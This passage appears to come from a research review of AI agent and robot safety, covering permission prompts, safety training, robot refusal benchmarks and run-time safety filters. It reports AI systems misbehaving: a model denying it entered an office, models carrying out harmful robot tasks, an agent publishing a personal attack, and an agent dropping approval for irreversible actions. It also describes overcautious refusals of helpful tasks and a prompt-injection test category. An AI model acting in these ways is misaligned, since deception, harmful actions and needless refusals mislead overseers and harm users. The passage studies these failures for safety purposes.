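$$\text{proceed} = 1 - pH, \qquad \text{ask} = 1 - c - (1-q)\,pH, \qquad \text{refuse} = 0$$

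Asking is better than proceeding when $qpH > c$. The table uses invented values of $p = 0.02$ and $c = 0.1$.

| File to delete | Proceed | Ask a careful user | Ask a user who misses half the mistakes | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary file, $H = 1$ | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Only copy of a thesis, $H = 100$ | −1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0 |

The agent should delete a temporary file without asking, but ask before deleting a thesis. If the user tends to click "yes" without reading, refusing to delete the thesis is better than asking.

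*DelegationBench* (2026) tests this kind of judgment with pairs of scenarios that differ in one detail, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. It also distinguishes asking for permission from asking for a missing fact, such as Jane Smith's dose. Three computer science students labelled 156 scenarios. A majority chose acting in 69 scenarios, asking permission in 71, requesting a fact in 8 and refusing in 1. But their agreement on whether the agent should act immediately was moderate (0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so an agent can't satisfy everyone.

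Frequent questions also make people less careful. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites long-standing research on alarm fatigue, in which people ignore warnings because they see so many. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping reviews under time pressure. The study recommends that prompts state whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it can't. It also notes that "deny" is ambiguous, since a user who blocks an agent from reading a password file may be ruling out only that file or anything that requires the password.

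An agent with a memory can make the problem worse by learning not to ask for approval. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to delete a minor file without checking first. The agent saves this as a general preference to skip approval "even for irreversible actions". Later, the user asks it to remove a failing step from a data-storage process, but that step also resets access rules. In ten runs without the saved note, the agent never did anything unsafe.

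Even a careful user can't catch an agent's mistake without being asked to confirm the action. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets either the user's application or the tool's server ask for confirmation. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) explains that some applications don't support questions from the server. The server then has to go ahead or refuse without the user's answer, and the standard doesn't specify which. Letting the agent mark an action as confirmed doesn't help, because the agent may be the one making the mistake.

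### Whether safety training weakens reasoning

Safety training may make a model over-cautious, and Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Tax* that it can also make a model worse at reasoning. They trained s1.1-32B, a model that had already been trained to reason through problems, on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with safe answers. They compared two datasets, one with short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, and another, SafeChain, with long reasoning.

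| Model | Average accuracy on maths and science | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After adding SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model very safe but left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Part of the damage may come from the format, since the examples taught the model to think briefly and then stop. The experiment also updated all of the model's weights without including any maths or science examples, which makes forgetting more likely.

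The results for two other models don't fit a fixed trade-off between safety and accuracy. SafeChain reduced harmful answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by 8.6 percentage points, while the model's accuracy on science questions fell by only 1 point. LIMO's accuracy fell by 8 points, and its harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

One response is to change fewer weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original grid of weights alone and adds a small correction:

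$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA$$

For a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, full training can change 25 million numbers. In the smallest version of LoRA, rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so training sets only 10,000 numbers. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that rank 1 made models about as safe as full training did and kept their reasoning close to its original level. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that full training on safety data could badly damage general ability, while LoRA barely affected it.

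Other researchers keep the full training but protect the model's reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RPSA, a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then uses reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples, with rewards that can be checked automatically.

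LoRA doesn't resolve the wider conflict between safety and helpfulness. Plaut used it for every training run and still found that safer agents were less helpful. LoRA can help a model stay good at maths, but the model still has to learn when to take actions such as changing a prescription.

### Whether stronger models are safer

Newer models are often safer, but neither size nor general ability guarantees safety. When GPT-5 mini scored the ToolEmu transcripts, safety rose from 1.34 for GPT-4.1 to 2.28 for GPT-5, and helpfulness rose slightly, from 2.56 to 2.66. GPT-5.2 was slightly less safe than GPT-5, scoring 2.12. Size made little difference to safety in the Llama 3.1 family, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.90 and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.98. Training probably explains more of the improvement than size does.

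Yang and colleagues likewise found that the large models usually blocked more disguised harm than the smallest ones but varied widely in how much authorised work they completed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have since been replaced, so their exact scores may not apply to current models.

Passing one safety test doesn't rule out failures elsewhere. In summer 2026, Anthropic still found harmful behaviour in frontier models when it ran simulations designed to provoke it. It also cites a real case in which an agent built with OpenClaw, a framework for autonomous agents, published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Anthropic has also published a report on unintended actions that Claude took during evaluations and internal use.

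## Robots controlled by general-purpose models: too compliant and too cautious

The models behind chatbots and software agents can also control robots, either by calling ready-made skills or by directing the arms' movements. Their safety training comes mostly from text, and it can leave them too compliant or too cautious when they control a robot. A model may carry out a dangerous request that it would refuse in a conversation. It may also refuse to check a swollen wrist for fractures when its instructions include an extra safety rule.

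Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises one explanation, which Alexander Robey, George Pappas and colleagues published in *Science Robotics*. A chatbot can treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous in every conversation, but the same request to a robot can be safe in one room and dangerous in another. Pouring hot water into a mug, for example, takes much the same motion as pouring it onto someone's hand.

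People can also trick a robot's model. In one case that Robey and colleagues cite, someone got a robot to deliver an explosive device just by presenting the instructions as film dialogue. The experiments below mostly use plain requests.

### The same situations in text and in simulation

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested the five latest generally available Claude models on six everyday scenarios. Each model answered written hypotheticals and controlled a simulated robot in the same situations.

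In text, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When controlling robots, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Handing over a knife and denying having entered the office look like different problems. A model that misreads the scene can hand over a knife without intending harm, and better perception would help. Poor perception doesn't justify the denials, because a model that only suspects it entered the office can report that uncertainty.

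Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and they warn that the rates don't reflect real use. The comparison with text is more informative, because someone who had tested these models only with written questions would have expected almost none of these failures.

### Refusal, failure and completion

Robocurve, a group that builds tests for AI-controlled robots, published RoboHarm in September 2026, a benchmark of five tasks for a pair of real robot arms. One task is to stab a baby doll, which the instruction describes only indirectly. The other four are to combine household items in ways that could cause an explosion, an electric shock, a battery fire or toxic fumes.

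Three models attempted each task 20 times. The counts below come from *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026).

| Model | Refused for safety | Completed the task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 60 | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 34 | 46 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 6 | 94 |

There were only 22 safety refusals in 300 trials, and 20 of them came from Fable on the doll task. Fable refused that task every time and never refused the other four.

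MolmoAct2 is a vision-language-action model (VLA) and cannot refuse in words. It completed the fewest dangerous tasks of the three, but much of this apparent safety comes from a lack of skill, so a more skilful version would complete more of them. Many of Fable's 46 unfinished trials were also failed attempts.

In a widely shared post, Jay Chooi of Robocurve gave success rates of 62% for Astra and 34% for Fable. Astra's figure is a share of its 97 attempts, while Fable's is a share of all 100 trials. Fable succeeded in about 43% of its attempts.

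A completed task also doesn't prove that harm occurred, because Robocurve's records don't fully establish whether the appliances had power or whether the containers held what their labels said. The trials measure whether a model would try to complete the task and whether it could.

### Naming the objects did not restore refusal

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by Robocurve and the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for the point at which models stop refusing. It gave seven models the same five tasks and changed only how the model took part. The robot rows in this table come from simulation.

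| What the model does | Refused |
|---|---|
| Gives a user written instructions | 73% |
| Describes its own plan as a robot, in writing | 84% |
| Writes a program that moves the robot | 25% |
| Sees camera images and moves the gripper | 19% |
| The same, with a list naming the objects | 18% |
| Sees camera images and sets the joint angles | 19% |

Most of the drop in refusals appears before the models receive any camera images. When they wrote programs without images, they still refused far less often than when they described a plan.

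The list of objects made no difference either. On the tasks that involved heat, an appliance and a battery, the models refused 172 of 210 times when they described their plan in writing. When they had the same list but controlled the gripper, they never refused. Sun and colleagues conclude that refusal learned in text does not generalise to action.

The results on real arms were similar. Six models controlled the arm by moving the gripper, and they refused 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, refused none of its trials on the real robot. The three models that set joint angles refused more often, in 41% of 252 trials, partly because Astra refused half of its trials with the appliance. It said it couldn't verify that the appliance was unplugged and cool, which a person nearby could have told it in a few seconds.

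In the transcripts from the real robot, the most common mistake was misidentifying the object. GPT-6 Sol never recognized the doll's human shape and mistook it for a bag, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in some runs.

In other runs, the model identified the objects but didn't reason about what would happen. Fable read both chemical labels in 21 of 22 trials and went ahead in 18 of them. In 174 runs where a model agreed to heat the pressurised container, no transcript mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models raise these dangers in text.

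In three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol went further and stabbed the doll after correctly identifying it. Stabbing a doll isn't violent in itself, but the model had refused to do it in every text sample with the same list of objects.

Naming the objects didn't help, even though misidentification appeared to be the most common mistake. This is probably because a model that fails to recognise a battery would often fail to consider what water does to it, even after being told what it is. If so, better cameras alone would do little for these tasks.

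The models also rarely reconsidered a task once they had started it. Of 214 safety refusals on the real robot, only 12 came partway through a task, and in 11 of those the relevant clue was already visible in the first image. This would be a serious weakness in a home, where a child can walk into the kitchen after the robot has started.

Each task had a single wording, and each combination of model, task and interface had only five simulated trials. An AI judge labelled the simulated runs. The follow-up also shares its tasks and some of its team with the September trials, so it isn't independent confirmation. *SayDo* (2026), another comparison of chat with robot control, covers six models and eleven simulated tasks. It warns against treating a good score as proof that a model is safe to put on a robot.

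### Force that can heal or injure

Refusing more often would fix many of these failures, but it would also keep robots from helping people in some cases. Setting a dislocated wrist and breaking a wrist both take a strong pull and twist on the joint, and a surgeon's incision and a stabbing both push a blade into the body. A limit on contact force that prevented these injuries would also prevent the treatments.

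*On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (Xie, Rice and Correll, 2025) presents two case studies of this problem. The researchers used three models that have since been replaced and asked them only for plans, so no robot touched anyone.

In the first case study, the model saw a picture with the robot's axes drawn on it and had to produce a wrench, which is the standard description of a push and twist in three dimensions:

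$$w = (F_x, F_y, F_z, \tau_x, \tau_y, \tau_z)$$

The $F$ values are the forces along each axis, and the $\tau$ values are the turning forces around each axis. Three requests were for helpful acts (setting a wrist, making a surgical incision and massaging a neck), and three were for violent acts on the same parts of the body. A plan counted if the size of its wrench was above 5, on a scale without physical units.

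The safeguard was the original version of Asimov's First Law, plus an instruction to stop if the answer might break that law. This version of the law could rule out life-saving surgery.

Across 1,800 queries, the safeguard reduced the rate of harmful plans from 53% to 19% and the rate of helpful plans from 50% to 38%. Plans for surgical incisions fell from 49% to 30% and those for setting wrists from 67% to 53%, while those for neck massage stayed at 33%.

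Each answer in the second case study was a grip strength, and any strength above zero counted as compliance. Two of the requests were harmful and four were helpful, including gently checking a swollen wrist or neck for fractures. Compliance with the harmful requests fell from 67% to 1.7%, or one answer in 60, while compliance with the helpful ones fell from 91% to 45%.

These averages suggest a steep trade-off, but the individual models don't.

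| Model | Harmful wrenches | Helpful wrenches | Helpful grips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 84% → 27% | 75% → 72% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55% → 32% | 44% → 25% | 99% → 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% → 0% | 31% → 18% | 73% → 0% |

Without the one-sentence safeguard, GPT 4.1 Mini agreed to every harmful grip. With it, the model agreed to at most one in 20 and still provided every helpful grip. Claude refused every harmful grip even without the safeguard, so the only effect of adding it was that Claude stopped providing all the helpful grips too.

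Part of Gemini's problem was that it often flagged a request as harmful and then planned a forceful movement anyway. Its average wrench for helpful tasks also fell from 5.1 to 3.6, and a gentle neck massage would count as unhelpful, so some plans that no longer counted as helpful may have been gentler versions of the same treatment. The study measures willingness and doesn't test whether the treatment would work, so a plan that pulled the wrist in the wrong direction would count as helpful.

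The safeguard also caught less harm when the prompt asked for more spatial and physical reasoning. This fits RoboHarm, where models stopped mentioning dangers once they had to work out movements. Working out the details of a motion may keep models from considering its result, although neither study tests this directly.

The helpful and harmful requests used the same pictures and differed only in their wording, so GPT 4.1 Mini's good result shows that it responded to the stated purpose. In a real home, the robot would also have to judge whether the person's wrist is dislocated and whether they want help.

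### Danger and the appearance of danger

In RoboHarm, the models' refusals matched how harmful a task looked more closely than how dangerous it was. When the six models moved the gripper on the real arms, they refused 70 of 118 trials (59%) that involved stabbing a doll, which hurts nobody. They refused only about 8% of trials on the other four tasks, which could injure people in the room.

The two Sol models never refused the doll task, while the other four models refused it 70 of 78 times. Both Claude models had agreed to every text request in which the user called the object a doll, but seeing the object through a camera made them doubt that it was one. Of the 69 refusals that came before the robot moved, 35 cited the possibility that the object was a real infant, and another 22 objected to what the act represents.

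Doubt about whether a scene is real can also lead a model to carry on with a task. In the simulated homes of *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), agents often called a baby a doll and continued with the task. The researchers therefore added a sentence to the instructions saying that the home and everything in the images were real.

This makes the other experiments harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues expect a model that suspects a test to refuse more often, which would inflate the refusal rates they measured. The baby example suggests that suspicion can also make a model less careful, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Suspicion could therefore bias results in either direction, including in tests with a simulated toddler.

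A written description removes doubt about what the objects are. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev et al., 2026) used such descriptions to test whether models respond to context. It took household actions and changed only the properties that matter for safety. For example, wiping a stove burner is dangerous when the burner is hot and safe when it is cold. Nine models judged 500 safe and 500 dangerous actions. Six of the models are shown here.

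| Model | Dangerous actions recognised | Safe actions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 72.2% | 88.6% |

A model that reacted only to the name of the action would do little better than guessing, so these models use the context. But the models that caught the most dangerous actions also raised the most false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro labeled nearly a quarter of the safe actions dangerous. If danger were as rare as in the earlier AI judge example (1% of steps), about 96% of its warnings would be false alarms. The true figure is probably lower, because most of a robot's ordinary actions are further from any hazard than these examples. The prompt's general safety reminder may also have caused some of the false alarms.

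Qwen3-32B was better than GPT-4.1 and Llama at recognising both safe and dangerous actions, so GPT-4.1 and Llama could improve at recognising one kind without getting worse at the other. Choosing between Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3 Pro involves a trade-off, because each is better at recognising one kind.

### From recognising hazards to making a plan

Farag and colleagues then asked the models to plan whole tasks, such as microwaving a slice of potato when there is a metal spoon in the microwave and the plate is dirty. The 243 tasks had about 12 potential hazards each. Gemini 3 Pro completed 78.19% of the tasks safely, and every other model completed less than 65% safely.

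They describe this as a substantial gap between recognising hazards and planning safely. Part of the gap may come from the number of hazards. If a model handles each hazard correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, it handles all 12 correctly with probability $q^{12}$. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 96.4% recognition rate would give 64%, even if the model had no special weakness in planning. Gemini's 99.2% would give 91%, well above its actual result, so the number of hazards doesn't explain the whole gap. The calculation is rough, because a plan may avoid some hazards and also has to complete the task.

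The definition of a hazard is also broad. Leaving a cabinet open breaks a safety rule, as does leaving the stove on. About seven of the 12 hazards concern the state of the room after the task, so some of the plans counted as unsafe may only be untidy. The benchmark grades hazards by severity, which makes it possible to separate untidy plans from dangerous ones.

### Safe plans and unsafe execution

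A safe plan still has to survive contact with the room. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, check both stages with temporal logic, a notation for rules about what happens over time. With $G$ for "always" and $F$ for "eventually", two household rules are

$$G\,\neg(\text{phone near water}), \qquad G\,(\text{stove on} \rightarrow F\,\text{stove off})$$

The first rule is that the phone must never be near water. The second is that whenever the stove is on, it must later be off.

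A program first checks the model's plan against the rules. It then runs the detailed actions in a simulator several times, joins the runs into a tree of possible outcomes, and checks every branch. The plan "Put the phone on the counter" can pass the first check but fail the second if the robot puts the phone where it could get wet. The method can miss a violation that doesn't occur in any of the sampled runs.

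The models in the first five rows received the scene as text, and those in the last three received images. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Plans successful and safe | Runs successful | Runs safe | Runs successful and safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.7 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 88.8 | 54.7 | 34.9 | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.6 | 55.3 | 26.9 | 11.1 |
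| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.3 | 58.0 | 30.7 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, images | – | 51.5 | 55.1 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5, images | – | 54.8 | 67.8 | 42.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, images | – | 30.5 | 77.3 | 15.6 |

DeepSeek had the best plans in the table, but only 15% of its runs were both successful and safe. Checking only the plans would have put it slightly ahead of GPT-5.5, whose rate of successful and safe runs was more than three times as high. The drop from plans to runs doesn't exactly measure execution errors, because the plans cover 91 tasks while the runs cover a wider set, and the rules for runs include physical details that a plan leaves out.

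Understanding the rules wasn't the main obstacle for the stronger models. When Zhan and colleagues asked models to translate written safety rules into temporal logic, Claude Sonnet 4 got 82.1% right and GPT-5.5 got 71.4%. Yet Sonnet 4 had far fewer safe runs.

Gemma had the highest share of safe runs and the lowest success rate. Only about half of its successful runs were safe, compared with 89% of its failures, so most of its safe runs were failures. GPT-5.5 was safer when it succeeded, with 76% of its successes safe and 48% of its failures.

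Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only model in the table tested with both text and images. With images, its success rate fell by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of its successes that were safe rose from 26% to 56%, so failing more often can't be the only reason its safety improved. Images may show how close objects are to each other in a way the text didn't, but the results don't establish the reason.

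### Where a trade-off remains

Many of these failures involve no trade-off. Every *CAPSafe* task has at least one safe plan, and the model has a complete description of the room, so an unsafe plan is a planning error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusals to grip a swollen wrist prevented no harm, because it had already refused the harmful grips. Refusing RoboHarm's dangerous tasks would not have deprived sensible users of anything they want.

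Poor perception explains the incident with the doll that looked like a bag, and it probably contributed to the one with the toddler and the knife. But it doesn't explain why Fable went ahead after reading two chemical labels, or why it made its denials about the office.

A real trade-off remains when the robot can't find out which situation it is in. Suppose someone asks it to pull hard on a person's wrist. If the wrist is dislocated, the treatment is worth 1. If it isn't, the pull causes an injury with a cost of 20. With a probability $p$ that the wrist isn't dislocated, the average value of pulling is

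$$(1-p) - 20p = 1 - 21p$$

The robot should help only if $p$ is below about 4.8%. At $p = 10\%$ it should refuse, even though nine out of ten people who ask would benefit. If it were trained to be more willing, it would help those nine but injure the tenth.

If a nurse examines the wrist and $p$ falls to 1%, the value of pulling rises from −1.1 to 0.79, so the robot can help without accepting more risk. A closer look can also reduce uncertainty about a shape that may be a doll or a baby, provided the robot looks before it picks up the knife.

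## Safety checks that run while the robot acts

Developers can also leave the policy alone and add a run-time check, a safeguard outside the policy that inspects or changes its actions while the robot operates. ShieldVLA instead changes the policy itself and needs no run-time check. A run-time check works even when developers can't retrain the model, and it can cover hazards missing from the training data. But safety still conflicts with capability, because the check adds delay, raises false alarms and prevents some movements.

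### Slowing down near an obstacle

A common check on movement uses a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define as follows. The designer chooses a margin $h$ that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a hand near a wine glass, $h$ could be the distance between them. The check allows only actions that satisfy

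$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero.

With $\alpha(h) = h$, the permitted closing speed equals the remaining distance per second. If the hand is 20 cm from the glass and the policy commands it to move towards the glass at 0.5 m/s, the check limits it to 0.2 m/s, falling to 0.1 m/s at 10 cm. After $t$ seconds the distance is $20e^{-t}$ cm, so the hand never reaches the glass and takes about 3 seconds to come within 1 cm, instead of 0.4 seconds at 0.5 m/s.

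The check makes the smallest change to the policy's action $u_{\text{policy}}$ that satisfies the rule:

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

If the hand is also moving sideways past the glass, the sideways part of the motion stays the same.

The designer can reduce the delay by choosing a steeper $\alpha$. With $\alpha(h) = 10h$, the hand can keep moving at 0.5 m/s until it is 5 cm away, and it comes within 1 cm after about 0.46 seconds. But it has to brake in the last few centimetres, so an error of 3 cm in the glass's estimated position matters much more.

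### AEGIS and its guarantee

AEGIS, the system introduced in *VLSA*, adds such a check to an existing VLA, with $\alpha(h) = 10h$. Before the robot moves, AEGIS has to find the obstacle:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector draws a box around it.
3. Depth readings from two cameras turn the box into a cloud of 3D points. AEGIS discards the farthest 20% as likely errors and keeps the largest cluster.
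4. AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around those points. Another ellipsoid represents the robot's hand.

From then on, the check keeps the two ellipsoids apart. *VLSA* proves that the hand can't hit the obstacle if the hand starts in a safe position, AEGIS has identified the right object, and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the hand and the object. The proof doesn't cover the forearm or any other object. Discarding a fifth of the points makes it harder for the ellipsoid to enclose the whole obstacle.

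The team tested AEGIS with the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ on SafeLIBERO, the simulated tabletop benchmark that SafeDojo also used. Each cell shows the result without AEGIS, then with it.

| Tasks | Runs without a collision | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% → 68.0% | 59.3% → 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% → 76.5% | 60.0% → 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% → 71.3% | 57.5% → 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% → 59.8% | 54.3% → 46.3% |
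| Average | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |

Success rose in three of the four groups, partly because the unprotected robot often knocked over an obstacle that then blocked its target. Success fell by 8 percentage points in the long tasks.

The remaining collisions show how often the proof's conditions fail in practice. *VLSA* attributes them mostly to identifying the wrong object, misjudging its position or underestimating its size, and sometimes to other parts of the arm hitting something.

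An outside test gave similar results. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) ran AEGIS with a different model to identify the obstacle and found collisions in 30.75% of runs. The robot completed the task safely in 49.75% of runs, compared with 15.06% without AEGIS. But the share of runs in which the robot avoided the obstacle and then failed the task rose from 1.5% to 19.5%.

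### Obstacles that move

AEGIS's calculation takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, but finding the obstacle is much slower. Agarwal's system took about 1.6 seconds on a laptop to name and detect one. AEGIS therefore looks for the obstacle only once, so its information goes out of date if the obstacle moves.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested safety filters by adding moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. With a filter that knew the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it, the robot collided in about 71% of runs, hardly better than the 76% without a filter. With the paper's own filter, which follows every object, it collided in 27%.

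This takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available for each control step, on a workstation with two powerful graphics processors. The filter also treats everything except the robot's current target as an obstacle. In long tasks with a stationary obstacle in the robot's path, the robot succeeded 35% of the time with this filter and 48% with the simpler one.

Agarwal uses a filter that needs less computation. It follows the obstacle's movement in the camera image, which takes about 3 milliseconds every fifth step, and it also protects the wrist and forearm. In simulations with moving obstacles, the filter reduced the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3%, while the success rate hardly changed (62.9% to 61.4%). In tests on a small physical arm, the robot touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 without it. It finished the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it.

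When no movement satisfies all of a filter's rules, Agarwal's filter lets the policy's original action through, while the filter by Park and colleagues stops the robot.

### Avoiding the obstacle but failing the task

A safety filter can steer the robot into positions that no demonstration covered. The policy then has no example to follow, so the robot fails the task even though nothing has broken.

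Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested an AEGIS-style filter on a physical arm with an obstacle always in the direct path. Without a filter, the robot hit the obstacle in every run. The filter eliminated the collisions, but with $\pi_{0.5}$, success at putting a sponge in a basket fell from 30% to 5%, and at closing a drawer from 45% to 5%. Another VLA, GR00T N1.5, did better, with 40% success on both tasks.

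The team then trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on the same number of demonstrations, but had the operators take more varied paths, still with no obstacle in the way. With the filter on, success rose from 5% to 65% for the sponge and 75% for the drawer, again without collisions. The robot still needed the filter after this training. When the team switched it off in the sponge task, the robot collided in 20% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, but the gains in success are too large to be chance.

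Stopping the robot is simpler than steering it, but reduces its capability even more. In simulated driving, *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) found that a guard that could only stop the car had the lowest failure rate but didn't raise the success rate. A guard trained to suggest recovery actions could also intervene early enough for them to work.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that locks a robot arm's joints when it raises an alarm. Without the monitor, 83 of 180 runs with a fault became unsafe. Locking the joints prevents harm but leaves the task unfinished. After the team updated the policy, the robot completed 56% of runs with a fault, up from 7%, and fewer than 1% were unsafe.

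### Hazards that distance doesn't measure

A filter like AEGIS measures only distance, so it misses semantic hazards. It can keep a robot's hand from touching a laptop but still let the robot carry a glass of water over the keyboard.

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) translate some of these dangers into limits on the robot's motion. Their system builds a labelled 3D map of the scene and queries GPT-4o about each object, for example whether a cup of water may pass above it. If not, a safety filter keeps the cup out of the space above the object. The filter can also keep the cup upright and slow the hand's approach.

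When a person steered a robot carrying water near some books, an ordinary geometric filter allowed violations of these rules in 65% of time steps, while the semantic filter allowed none. That result shows that the filter enforces its rules, but not that the rules are right. On a separate test set, GPT-4o found 99% of the necessary rules, but only 60% of the rules it proposed were necessary. The rest would needlessly limit where the robot could move or slow it down.

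Judging meaning also takes longer than measuring distance. Li and colleagues describe reasoning checks that run about once a second. That is too slow to correct a moving hand, so these checks have to approve an action before it starts.

### LEASH and its three gates

LEASH does this for robots controlled by general-purpose models. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, place three gates between the planner and the robot:

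1. The task gate checks the instruction against the current camera images. It can end the task.
2. The action gate checks each action or skill the planner proposes. If it rejects one, the planner has to propose another.
3. The commit gate pauses a long skill just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something, because the scene may have changed since the skill began.

In one example, the robot has to move a cup of water to a coaster on the other side of a laptop. The task gate approves the task, but the action gate rejects a route over the laptop. The planner then finds a route around it, and the commit gate checks that the cup is above the coaster before the robot lets go.

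The planner and the gates share a written policy of 13 safety rules. Some cover sharp objects, heat, liquids, medication and allergies. Under the policy, the planner must look for a safer method before refusing. Under a separate guide, it should aim to complete tasks safely and avoid unnecessary refusals.

Each gate uses Jev, a decision model that answers a fixed question with a score from 0 to 1 instead of text. A higher score means safer. The gate approves anything that scores above its threshold, which is 0.5 for the task and action gates and 0.3 for the commit gate.

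### Choosing a threshold

Raising a threshold blocks more dangerous actions but also more safe ones. Zhu and colleagues report no results for other thresholds, so the numbers below are invented. The planner proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and needs 20 seconds to replace a rejected action.

| Threshold | Dangerous actions approved | Safe actions rejected | Time lost to false rejections |
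|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 10 | 3 minutes |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50 | 17 minutes |
| 0.7 | 1 | 200 | 67 minutes |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 prevents one more dangerous action and adds 50 minutes. False rejections can also annoy users. *CATWAY* (2026) cites a study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that scores how likely a robot is to fail. Developers can set its alarm threshold using scores from successful runs, which should keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 5% of successful runs. This method does not control how many failures the detector misses. With 20 successful runs and a 5% limit, the standard calculation sets the threshold at the highest score among them, so one unusual run can make the detector much less sensitive. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports this problem in its own tests and notes that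 no single threshold is best.

### The RoboRisk tests

Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on RoboRisk, their benchmark of 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones.

| Category | Simulated / physical tasks | Example | What counts as safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 29 / 3 | Put a phone in water | Refusing or stopping in time |
| Plan repair | 21 / 4 | Move a cup past a laptop | Finishing safely |
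| Unexpected event | 15 / 2 | A cat jumps into the basket the robot is filling | Stopping safely when it happens |
| Injected instruction | 12 / 2 | A note tells the robot to put a power bank in water | Ignoring the note and finishing |
| Memory | 15 / 2 | Hand over a pan that was heated earlier | Doing the safe steps and stopping before the harmful one |

A robot that refused everything in simulation would have a harm rate of zero and a safe success rate of 32%, because a safe refusal counts as success in the refusal category. The Dream API, a commercial robot service, came close to this on 13 adapted tasks. It caused no harm, but its safe success rate was only 28.2%, and it had no safe successes in plan repair, injection or memory.

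The table gives results without LEASH, then with it. Each model had 276 simulated runs and 13 physical ones. People judged every run. Harm includes dangerous situations that caused no damage, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

| Model | Simulated harm | Simulated safe success | Physical harm | Physical safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% → 0% | 78.99% → 80.80% | 2 → 0 | 9 → 11 |
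| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% → 1.45% | 72.10% → 78.62% | 5 → 0 | 6 → 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% → 12.68% | 23.19% → 51.09% | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% → 5.80% | 75.00% → 79.71% | 2 → 0 | 8 → 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 → 0 | 7 → 11 |
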